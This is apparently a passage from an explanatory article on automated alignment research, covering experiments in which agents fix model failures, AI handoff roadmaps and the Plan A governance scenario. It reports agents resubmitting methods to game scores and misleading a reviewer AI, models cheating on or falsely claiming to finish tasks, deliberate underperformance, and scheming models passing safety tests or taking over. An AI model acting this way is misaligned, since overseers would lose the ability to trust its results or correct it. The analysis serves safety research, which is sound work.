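A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half its headroom. Each failure had three to five tests. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean so that a method could not succeed by doing well on only some tests. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the headroom on three tests, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

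| Failure | Behaviour to be reduced | Headroom closed | Size of larger model in follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Saying, under pressure, what it privately knows is false | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the material it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Agreeing to a harmful request that is in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
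| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
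| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

The methods transferred better than those in the first study. For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains also held when the researchers applied a leading method to a larger model. For deception, the method that the agents developed on a model with two billion parameters also worked on one with nine billion. The methods also did better than the untrained models in nearly all of the open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Using several tests for each failure seems to have mattered, because methods that the agents developed against a single test did not generalise.

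The improvements came with losses in other abilities that the main results don't show. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that this check only caught drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The method that nearly eliminated reward hacking also lowered the model's mathematics score by ten points, and a company would hesitate to ship a fix that made its product this much worse.

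### The comparison with human researchers

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the failures. These people had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the headroom and the best agent method closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

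Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people submitted one proposal and could not revise it or see a result, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were all equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would still be about eight points above the true value. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and better incentives, might also have had stronger ideas.

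The study shows that agents can search through fixes for about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers paid people. It doesn't show that agents are better alignment researchers than people. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, agents should find promising methods, and people should then refine them.

Human ideas didn't help the agents either. In 30 runs that started from a human idea, agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Giving each of five agents a different human idea made no difference, although varied starting points had helped a lot in the first study. This may be because the literature survey already gave every agent a range of methods to start from. In a single test on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

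### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a current model could align a slightly more capable one, the step on which any series of aligned successors depends. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's own alignment training. Sonnet 5's solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

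This is encouraging, but the two models were close in capability. They score 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capability index, a difference of about seven weeks at the pace of progress that Epoch AI estimates. The early version had also already had some training on alignment-related data. Sonnet 5 optimised the model against the same kind of AI-run audit that produced the final score, so the result is weak evidence about behaviour that the audit misses. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers add many new abilities.

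In the study, a monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases agents built training data that imitated a test, and in eight they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the reported results came from a flagged method.

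The rate is low, but it counts only the cheating the monitor found. Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, so it was checking other copies of itself. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Research without a score

Carlsmith divides AI research into three kinds by how well people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, which includes both Anthropic studies, a single measurement shows whether an attempt succeeded. In normal science, such as most biology, people also have to interpret results, but they keep correcting their mistakes through new experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research can't be checked by experiment or mathematics, so people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it.

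Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can check it, regardless of how deep its ideas are. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. Philosophy and long-range forecasting do count, and disagreements in those fields last for generations. Some alignment research is similar, including working out how a future system might go wrong, choosing an overall strategy, and deciding whether the evidence in a safety case is enough.

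Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because he thinks most of the work needed to build a good automated researcher is normal science. Developers could automate that work first, then use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, they could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test which forms of AI assistance let physicists from other fields use the model to reach those results. A method that worked there might also help people judge alignment arguments they couldn't judge unaided.

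Experiments like this need a known answer to compare with, and conceptual work usually lacks one. It is also harder for a reviewer to check an AI's claim that a safety argument has no flaws than its claim to have found one. The reviewer can examine a reported flaw, but if the AI reports none, the reviewer has to trust that it looked properly and would have recognised one.

### Slop

An automated researcher with no hidden goals could still mislead people by producing slop, which is output that passes a shallow review but is wrong. Training on human ratings encourages slop. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that slop alone could lead a developer to release a dangerously misaligned system while believing it was safe.

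They expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Training removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors will also be unlike any a person would make, so reviewers will not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the next system is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing. The risk is then about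 5%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions, possibly without anyone noticing.

Science usually recovers from errors like these. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But if developers are wrong about whether a powerful AI is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it. Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with capabilities research, where a bad idea usually leads to a failed training run, and researchers can try again.

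Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, neither of which is ready. Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to tasks they can't, but it would be hard to confirm that it had. They could also use debate and similar methods to split a hard judgement into easier ones, but those methods mostly assume that the easier judgements can be combined simply, which is untrue when their uncertainties are linked. Prover-estimator debate is a partial exception, but only for stable arguments.

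Current models already show evidence of slop, and it gets worse as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests by the models' developers on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. People can still catch many of these errors easily, partly because current models often write down what they are about to do. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment methods that look good under these conditions may not work on systems beyond human level.

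### Sabotage

Carlsmith describes two ways a scheming AI could undermine research. It could sabotage its work by deliberately hiding flaws in it, or it could sandbag by holding back good work that it is able to do. Reviewers who can catch honest mistakes may still miss sabotage, because the AI can choose errors that will stay hidden for months. Even a perfect reviewer could not detect sandbagging from the finished work, since a deliberately mediocre paper need not contain anything false.

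Carlsmith sees three ways to get useful research despite this danger. The first capable systems might not be schemers. When he wrote the essay, he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and systems built in much the same way might not scheme either. If they do, developers might detect the scheming and remove it. As a last resort, developers could limit a scheming AI to work they can check very thoroughly and block its chances to escape or manipulate people. Carlsmith calls this option scary and would rather slow down AI development than rely on it. It would also work mostly for research that can be scored or tested with a clear experiment, so people would have to do most of the conceptual work.

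Anthropic thinks it plausible that within a couple of years it will develop models that could automate much of AI research. It wants to study sabotage and sandbagging soon because those models would also work on the first high-stakes alignment projects.

In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Poor results could come from lack of skill, carelessness or intent, and each would need a different response. Developers would find it especially hard to tell these causes apart in Astra, because OpenAI has doubts about catching deliberate underperformance. AISI found that Astra did not sabotage safety research, which is some reassurance, but a model can deliberately underperform without sabotaging anything.

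### Time

Even a trustworthy automated researcher might not have enough time. Carlsmith thinks developers could fail because they devote too little computing power, staff time or effort to the work, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent research to train on and few experts to judge new work. He has no clever answer to these problems, and thinks developers have to invest the resources and slow capabilities research enough for alignment research to keep up. Automation shortens the pause they need, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to do the work during an intelligence explosion.

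The August study suggests that alignment research may fall behind even if agents do all of it. Its agents made quick progress because each experiment took about half an hour. Some of the worst failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so experiments on them would take much longer. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, so that agents spend their time on the most promising ones. The agents also need a test for each failure before they can start on it, and nobody has written tests for failures that will first appear in more capable systems.

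## Handing safety work over to AI at the lowest sufficient capability

Anthropic's researchers want people to keep designing the tests and refining the results while agents do more of the alignment research. But human review will become a weaker check as the agents get faster. For example, agents might finish 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. Human reviewers might still have to approve everything, but they would probably not notice if the agents were making up safety results.

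The safety researcher Joshua Clymer uses those 10,000 tasks to show how human oversight could end in practice before anybody decides to end it. Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that developers should prepare for this point and choose it deliberately. Under his plan, they would hand over to AI systems nearly all the work of aligning successors, managing other risks and choosing a strategy. Before the handoff, they would stop at an AI only slightly more capable than this work requires, preferably one without a qualitative advantage over the best human experts, and make it trustworthy enough to do the work. People would never align a superintelligence themselves.

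Greenblatt recommends this approach for developers who are in a rush and can't get more time, though he would much rather they got more time. He and Thomas Larsen have since turned the idea into an alignment roadmap (2026), which they call a "very rough draft". It supplements AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario with policy recommendations.

### The four phases

Greenblatt and Larsen wrote the roadmap for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months. They assume that its leaders will give up a lot to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, for example by slowing down for several months. These leaders still lean towards going ahead and would take large risks to win.

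The first phase, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI makes AI research labour more than three times as fast, or can do almost all of the job a fairly senior research engineer had in early 2025. Greenblatt and Larsen think AI before then is too weak to pose major existential risks directly or to transform safety research. If Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold speed-up in research labour is right, Anthropic has already left this phase.

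In the second phase, AI systems are very useful for safety research but could be scheming. The company restricts and monitors the systems it does not yet trust, and gets as much safety work out of them as it can. Greenblatt expects AI to speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety work is harder to check. In one of his estimates, the speed-up in safety research is the speed-up in capability research raised to the power 0.6. If AI makes capability research 15 times as fast, it would therefore make safety research only about five times as fast. The company would then fall further behind on safety unless it slowed down.

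The third phase, a pause, starts when an AI has enough general ability for a handoff, whether or not it is aligned. Such an AI can automate AI research and technical safety work, perhaps after some narrow extra training, but it may still be scheming. The company stops making its systems generally more capable and uses most of its lead to make this one trustworthy. It saves the rest for the AI systems to use after the handoff.

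Greenblatt and Larsen would pause at this threshold because a month of pause produces more safety research when AI does more of the work, while going past the threshold adds danger. A company with an unusually large lead could also pause earlier. But in the rushed case, Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some risk of losing control on the way to the threshold so that they had more time after reaching it.

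In the fourth phase, after the handoff, people inside the company no longer need an overall strategy. The AI systems have to keep aligning more capable successors and deal with competitors who may be less careful. Greenblatt and Larsen sketch four ways the AIs could prevent a misaligned superintelligence. They could find a cheap alignment method and share it, outrace everyone, help bring about regulation or an agreement, or sabotage rival projects. Sabotage could go as far as the company taking over the world, so even a technically successful handoff could end very badly for most people. A commenter on *The Checklist*, another plan for making AI safe, asks for a clear exit plan and an argument that the final state is acceptable, which the four sketches are far from providing.

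If a handoff looks too dangerous, the company could stop, let its rivals overtake it, and give them whatever safety methods it has found. Greenblatt and Larsen find it plausible that this will look like the obvious right choice in hindsight, but they think chief executives are very unlikely to agree to it.

They think real companies will probably make their systems more capable too quickly and will also hand over safety work too late because keeping people involved sounds safer than it is. The handoff would then happen by default, as people lost track of what the AIs were doing.

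### The Basin of Good Deference

The first AIs to take over safety work don't have to be perfect if they can improve on their starting point. Christiano hoped that corrigible systems would help their overseers make them more corrigible. Greenblatt requires more than corrigibility, because an obedient AI with poor judgement could build a dangerous successor by mistake. He says an AI is in the "Basin of Good Deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems it builds are even more aligned, wise and competent, without causing a catastrophe in the process.

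After the handoff, the AIs have to be both able and willing to do all of the following:

- accept correction and shutdown from an agreed group of people, be honest with them, and never manipulate them or seize power;
- align their successors, including on questions where nobody can check the answer;
- improve their own judgement and any other skills that lag behind their general ability;
- handle dangers from elsewhere, such as misaligned AI in other projects, hostile states and terrorists with bioweapons;
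- buy more time when they need it;
- decide when to build more capable AI and when to wait;
- leave long-term questions of value, such as how people should govern the Earth, to people.

Willingness matters separately from ability, because an AI might be capable of excellent strategic thinking but use it only where somebody would notice. Greenblatt aims for a situation about as acceptable as having the work done by a diverse group of well-meaning human safety researchers running as software. He leaves open which people the AIs should answer to, though the answer matters a great deal.

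The AIs would also have to stay aligned through an enormous amount of work. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. At that speed, each copy would do almost 17 years of human-speed work in four months. Over that time, the copies could drift away from their original aims or persuade each other of something false. He guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting AIs to safely match top experts for even a month, and that extending that to a decade is easier.

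AI safety experts disagree sharply, but Greenblatt mostly doesn't see this as a sign that expert-level judgement is inadequate. He thinks the judgement of people as different as Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares would be good enough, though worse judgement within that range could make the work several times slower. The AIs could settle some disputes by experiment and, for the rest, pursue several approaches at once. This seems reasonable for a dispute about which training method works, but it is less reassuring for one about whether to build the next system at all, where one wrong decision might be disastrous.

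At first, people can do the parts of the work that the AIs can't yet do well. For example, if the AIs are good at everything except strategy, people can keep making the strategic decisions until a later system can take over. This works only while there is time for the AIs to wait for people.

Nobody has shown that the basin exists. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like it does, and worries more that it is very hard to reach. Each generation of AI has to pass on less error than it inherited. The earlier argument required this for corrigibility, and handing over safety work requires it for judgement as well.

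### Why a weaker system is the safer choice

Greenblatt thinks that, among AIs capable enough to do safety work, the less capable ones are better to trust with it. People can oversee a weaker system more easily on any given task, so they have a better chance of training it to pursue what they want. He also expects more capable systems to be more likely to scheme, and to be better at hiding it if they do more of their reasoning internally. People also have a slightly better chance of recovering from a mistake with a weaker system, though he doesn't put much hope in this.

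Waiting for a smarter AI can save little time, even though speed is the usual argument for waiting. Suppose people need three months to prepare a safe handoff, and the AIs then have to do work that would take people 20 months. The whole process takes four months if the AIs work at 20 times human speed, and just over three if they work at 500 times human speed. The faster system saves about a quarter of the time, and it would save less if people needed even one extra week to make it trustworthy. The first AIs can also decide for themselves whether to hand over to a more capable system, and they can spend far longer on the question than people could.

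The argument works only if an AI can be capable enough for a handoff without being capable enough to be extremely dangerous, which may not be possible. A handoff involves questions on which there is very little data, so the AI might need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. An AI that could do that would also have far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, so it might soon become far better than people at nearly everything. Greenblatt guesses that a handoff doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident, and he says the uncertainty makes his proposal look substantially less attractive.

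Aschenbrenner doubted that the first automated researchers would be merely human-level, because AI ability is uneven. This unevenness causes a similar problem for a handoff, because the conceptual skills it needs may well arrive last.

Developers could try to teach AI these skills sooner. They could train a model on forecasting, where a clear score eventually becomes available, or on games that require decisions under heavy uncertainty, and hope that better judgement carries over to AI strategy. They could also pay experts to produce and assess large amounts of conceptual work. Commercial incentives will probably help, since customers want AI that handles difficult, open-ended tasks well. But customers are unlikely to notice whether a model is good at research on scheming, and a scheming model might look like a better product than an honest one. The training could also make the dangerous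 systems arrive sooner, because an AI with better judgement may be better at AI research too.

### Paying for alignment with lead time

After the handoff, the AIs have to do extra work to keep each successor aligned and wise. Greenblatt calls the cost a tax, which he measures against the effort that goes into capability:

tax = effort to stay in the basin / effort to increase capability.

The tax could be close to zero if people found a general solution before the handoff, or 1,000% if alignment took ten times as much work as capability.

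For example, suppose the AIs have to build three more generations before they can deal with every outside danger. Each generation takes one month of capability work, and the tax is 100% for the first, 50% for the second and 20% for the third. The alignment work takes 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 months, for a total of 4.7 months. A reckless rival that starts from the same level and skips the alignment work needs only three months. The careful company therefore has to reach the handoff at least 1.7 months before its rival gets to the same level.

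If the tax on the first generation were 1,000%, the company would need a lead of 10.7 months, which is nearly all of the longest lead in the roadmap, even before counting any pause to prepare. The AIs can reduce the lead they need by delaying the rival. If they arranged an agreement that held it back for a month, a required lead of 1.7 months would fall to 0.7. They could also publish better alignment methods, which might make the rival less dangerous without slowing it down.

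The calculation assumes that both companies work equally fast and that alignment and capability work compete for the same computers. Greenblatt expects the tax to fall over time because he thinks extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, helps alignment research more than capability research. As AIs get smarter, thinking becomes abundant while the number of chips stays much the same. But he does not rule out that alignment will stay hard. Chen and colleagues noted that the worst failures may take days to appear, which is a reason to worry because extra thinking can't shorten an experiment much.

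Greenblatt tentatively estimates that if the first AIs are not scheming and are already well into the basin, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He gives no calculation for this figure. The estimate assumes that the company has already solved scheming, which may be the hardest part of the problem. Greenblatt sets scheming aside for most of the essay, but he thinks it accounts for most of the remaining risk when a developer works hard on safety and has months to spare.

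### Testing whether an AI is ready

Greenblatt would test candidate AIs mainly by watching what they do. Like Carlsmith, he suggests keeping known results in some field out of an AI's training data and seeing whether it can reach them. Clymer would do this with two recent years of AI safety research. People could also ask the AI to reproduce safety research that organisations such as MIRI never published. Ordinary work provides evidence too, because researchers will notice whether an AI's suggestions turn out better than their own.

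Short tests are weak evidence of how AIs will do on projects that last for years. But the AIs work so fast that a developer could test them on a long project. If the AIs will have five months after the handoff, the developer could spend one month on a trial project. At 50 times human speed, each copy would do about four years of work in that month, and people would have to extrapolate only to a project five times as long. The bottleneck is checking the result, because people may need many months or even years to assess a project that consists largely of messy conceptual argument.

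Greenblatt therefore also wants developers to measure how much alignment depends on good supervision. They could train one model with careful expert review of week-long projects and another with quick review of hour-long ones, then have experts examine harder work by both. If the second model did much worse, its good behaviour would have depended on people being able to check its work, and would probably fail on tasks that nobody can check. If the two did equally well, developers would have a better reason to expect good behaviour to carry over to those tasks. They would also have to keep some tests out of training, since a model can learn to pass the tests it trains on.

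Scheming undermines all of this, because a capable schemer behaves well during testing in order to be put in charge. Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI is trustworthy, a 30% chance that it is careless and a 20% chance that it is scheming. A trustworthy AI or a capable schemer passes the tests 95% of the time, and a careless AI passes 10% of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it is careless drops from 30% to about 4%, but the chance that it is scheming rises from 20% to about 27%, because the tests filter out most careless systems but few schemers. Retraining every system that fails until it passes would make this worse.

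The developer has to rule out scheming some other way before relying on these tests. Greenblatt and Larsen mainly hope to study models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, and to find methods that prevent or detect scheming in them. Those methods may not work on a schemer that arose naturally. If this fails, they think the most promising alternative is to ensure that a model cannot plan without leaving reasoning that people can monitor. GPT-6 Astra was a step away from that goal.

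Time pressure also makes the testing worse. Greenblatt says testing would probably be "a huge mess" if developers had only a few months, because it takes a lot of human judgement that AIs cannot replace until they are ready for the handoff. He thinks a few years would make it much easier, but even then he expects the tests to help developers improve their systems more than to provide strong assurance.

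### Three ways to pass the task on

Clymer distinguishes three jobs that people could give the first trusted AI. In a one-time handoff, it does all the remaining work, up to and including building a safe superintelligence. In an iterated handoff, it only has to build a more capable AI that people or AIs can trust with the next step. In the advisory version, it investigates whether people should trust it with either of those jobs, and they follow its advice.

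A one-time handoff requires the most trust, because a single system has to stay aligned through work that is nothing like its tests. An iterated handoff requires less of each system and resembles Greenblatt's plan most closely, but every handoff in the sequence has to succeed. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. A small step up in capability pushes the ball up the side, and it rolls back as the AIs find and repair whatever the step broke. A large enough step pushes it over the edge. He doesn't know whether real systems behave like this.

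Taking advice from the AI could save people a lot of analysis and seems the most cautious approach, but a scheming AI would recommend itself, and an honest one might overlook something nobody had told it to consider. Clymer therefore wants people to understand the later steps themselves. He would combine the three approaches so that each provides some protection if another fails.

He also considers a handoff justified, even if it isn't absolutely safe, when the AIs are more capable than the people they replace at everything relevant to the job and at least as trustworthy. People make mistakes, leak secrets and get tired of false alarms, so keeping them involved is not automatically safer. He expects capability to be fairly easy to establish and trustworthiness to be much harder.

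A hundred thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake, which a hundred human researchers would rarely do because their backgrounds differ. Clymer gives the example of a piece of philosophy that spreads through the copies and changes their values. A human overseer might notice this and stop it. He therefore requires that the AIs' failures be no more alike than those of people and AIs working together. This condition is demanding, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

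### Objections to a handoff

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that a safe handoff requires having already solved the whole problem. To choose an AI that can align a superintelligence, people would have to recognise good work on that problem, and if they could, they would not need much help. Clymer considers a similar complaint, that a handoff is like hiring for a job you don't know how to do. He replies that researchers will have seen their AIs prove them wrong repeatedly, until it is clear that the AIs' judgment is better than their own.

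His reply works for questions that experiments settle soon enough for people to track which answers were right. It is weaker for claims about systems that nobody has built, as is Leike's argument that research is easier to judge than to do. But Wentworth's objection is too strong, because people only have to align a system whose work they can still partly judge. The AIs would then bring far more labour to the rest of the problem. Clymer points out that six months at ten times human speed would give each AI the equivalent of five years. A handoff therefore makes the problem smaller, but people still have to deal with scheming and judgement that nobody can check.

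Other critics think people should not hand safety work over to AIs at all, however well the AIs do in tests. A handoff may be impossible to reverse, and a successful one still has dangers. AI Futures warns that even if a company aligned its AIs, a single person or a tiny group could control the world's only superintelligences for months.

Greenblatt answers that a company that keeps increasing capability is already taking most of the risk, whatever it calls its arrangements. People could keep the final say on the biggest strategic decisions, but he doubts this would make the handoff much less demanding, because they would be relying on the AIs' advice. This reply is strong in a race, since people who approve work they can't follow are not really in control. It is much weaker if governments can stop the race, because people could then keep AI at a level they can still oversee.

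### The chances in a rushed handoff

Greenblatt and Larsen say of their own roadmap that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". This is compatible with Greenblatt's 90% estimate, which applies only after a good start. If a bad start always ends in failure and a good start succeeds 90% of the time, the plan needs about a 56% chance of a good start to have an even chance of success. If the chance of a good start is 40%, the plan succeeds 36% of the time.

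*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes five situations by how much political will there is to make AI safe. The roadmap covers one of them.

| Plan | Who makes room for safety work | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months of lead time |
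| D | A small team inside a company with little interest in the problem | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The roadmap is a version of Plan C that widens the range of lead times to between one and twelve months. Greenblatt thinks people who want to reduce the risk should mostly work on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a great deal.

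Even Plan C may be optimistic. AI Futures, whose authors include Greenblatt and Larsen, says the winner of the race is unlikely to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own to reduce existential risk. A company without a lead would fall behind if it took the pause that makes the handoff safer.

The plan also has no fixed standard that an AI must meet before the handoff. Greenblatt would compare a handoff with the alternatives available at the time. If a less careful rival were about to take the lead, he thinks it could make sense to hand safety work over even to AIs that are probably scheming. That may be the right choice in a desperate situation, but it means competition can lower the standard almost without limit.

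Even a company with enough time might waste it. An AI with good judgement might tell its developers that they have been reckless, which would give them a reason to train it to be less honest. They might also ignore its advice to slow down. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk. Such leaders would probably tell the AIs to go as fast as possible, no matter how many months of lead they had.

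## Plan A: a decade at or below expert level before superintelligence

Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their roadmap for a company that could spare at most a year. The roadmap supplements *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario they also helped write, in which governments stop the race and researchers get about ten years to prepare for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in July 2026.

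AI Futures recommends Plan A but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. The group tries to predict what would happen if they did. It wrote the plan as a year-by-year story because it thinks most AI policy proposals look much weaker once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

### The cap and its dates

In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. The US and China agree in 2029 to prevent this, and most other countries soon join them in a consortium. The table combines dates from ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* with Kokotajlo's account in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

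| Period | Limit on capability | Main alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | No new models, though existing ones stay in use | Setting up monitoring |
| 2030 to about 2035 | A ceiling that rises slowly to top-expert level | Controlling AIs that may be misaligned, and making them honest |
| About 2035 to 2039 | Top-expert level | Using those AIs to look for alignment methods that would work beyond expert level |
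| From 2040 | Looser limits | AIs check each successor on the way to superintelligence |

An AI at the cap is about as good as a top human expert at almost every profession. Companies could have built one in 2030, but they approach this level over several years and then stop completely. AI stays at or below expert level for the whole decade and is at expert level for only about five years of it.

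The cap limits how capable each AI is, but not how fast it thinks, and it allows an enormous number of copies. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person. The cap is meant to prevent a qualitative advantage while allowing advantages in speed, numbers and breadth. But a large enough collective might gain a qualitative advantage anyway, and tests of individual models would not show this.

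Uneven ability also makes it hard to decide where the cap should be. If it applied to a model's strongest field, development would stop while the model's judgement was still poor. But a model capped by its weakest field might be far better than any person at mathematics or hacking by the time it reached the cap. Using the weakest field is more dangerous, but the consortium would be tempted to do it because alignment research needs good judgement.

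### Hidden chips

Each country must be able to check that the other isn't secretly exceeding the cap. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They trace existing chips by checking customer records and looking for large data centres, then move them to licensed sites that both sides can inspect. AI Futures estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

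A country could use the other 1.5% of the chips to train a secret military AI. AI Futures calculates that it would take more than a decade for such an AI to undergo an intelligence explosion and give its owner a decisive advantage. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, estimates that an intelligence explosion would go about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. This allows a rough check. If the same relationship holds for a project with 1.5% of the chips, and so 67 times less computing power, its explosion would go about 26 times slower. One that took six months with all the chips would then take 13 years. But Larsen's interval gives a range of 5 to 22 years, so a secret project might finish before the ten years are over.

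A secret project would also need much less time if it stole a trained expert-level model, because it would then start at the cap. In the scenario, the consortium resumes development in January 2030 because it is confident it can prevent this. Larsen says it could stay paused for longer if it lacked that confidence. But the plan relies on the countries eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible.

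Better algorithms could undermine the cap too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $1 billion at the start of the decade would cost about $1,000 at the end. If only chips improved, at their estimated rate of 1.5-fold a year, it would cost about $17 million. The consortium therefore tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. But it also makes AI research public, so a secret project could use any better algorithm that somebody found.

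### What the extra time buys

Kokotajlo once asked about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), they typically answered that the lead would be about three months and that the company would give up a third of it.

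One month leaves little time to correct a mistake. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to start again with a different design. Suppose it takes a month to retrain an expert-level model in a new way and study the result. The company in the poll could do this once, while the consortium could do it 60 times in a row in five years. The company could run many experiments at once, but none could build on the results of the others.

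Extra time would also let developers fix problems they already know about. For instance, Kokotajlo says companies probably train models on some programming tasks that have no legitimate solution, which rewards cheating. The companies try to find and remove these tasks, but doing so isn't their highest priority in a race.

Some safety measures also make AI less efficient. A model might be five times as efficient if it reasoned in "neuralese", an internal form that people can't read, instead of writing its thoughts down. A company in a close race could hardly refuse such an advantage. Under Plan A, developers could give it up and keep their models' reasoning monitorable. GPT-6 Astra has made monitorability look harder to preserve in a race.

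Under Plan A, data centres that serve customers would keep their records private, but those that train leading models would publish theirs, including designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Many more people could then look for flaws in the systems, including academics, nonprofits and rival companies. By contrast, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's assessment. If companies or governments refuse full transparency, Kokotajlo would accept several independent auditors, though everyone else would then have to trust the auditors to be honest and competent.

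People also need time to decide what values AIs should have, and how far AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or search for moral truth. Computing power alone can't settle these questions, and even if an AI thinks at 100 times human speed, people will still weigh its arguments at their own pace. A long period at expert level would also give people some feedback on the AIs' judgement, because they could compare an AI's predictions about later models with what those models did.

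Researchers would get no such feedback about superintelligence, because the cap is meant to stop anyone from building it. They could have weak models supervise expert-level ones, or deliberately create misaligned models and study them, but these experiments are only stand-ins for tests on a superintelligence. If an alignment method fails only above expert level, ten years of experiments could give the same results as they would for a method that works.

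Hidden failures are also a problem below the cap. Kokotajlo says that researchers at MIRI expect the plan to go wrong before it produces trustworthy expert-level AIs, because the people in charge will approve designs that only seem aligned. Having time for many attempts could make this more likely. If each misaligned version has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and developers keep retraining without fixing the underlying cause, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions passes. Kokotajlo answers that researchers would learn how training produces honesty, as well as whether a model passes. He thinks they would probably succeed if governments carried out Plan A really well.

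### Raising the cap

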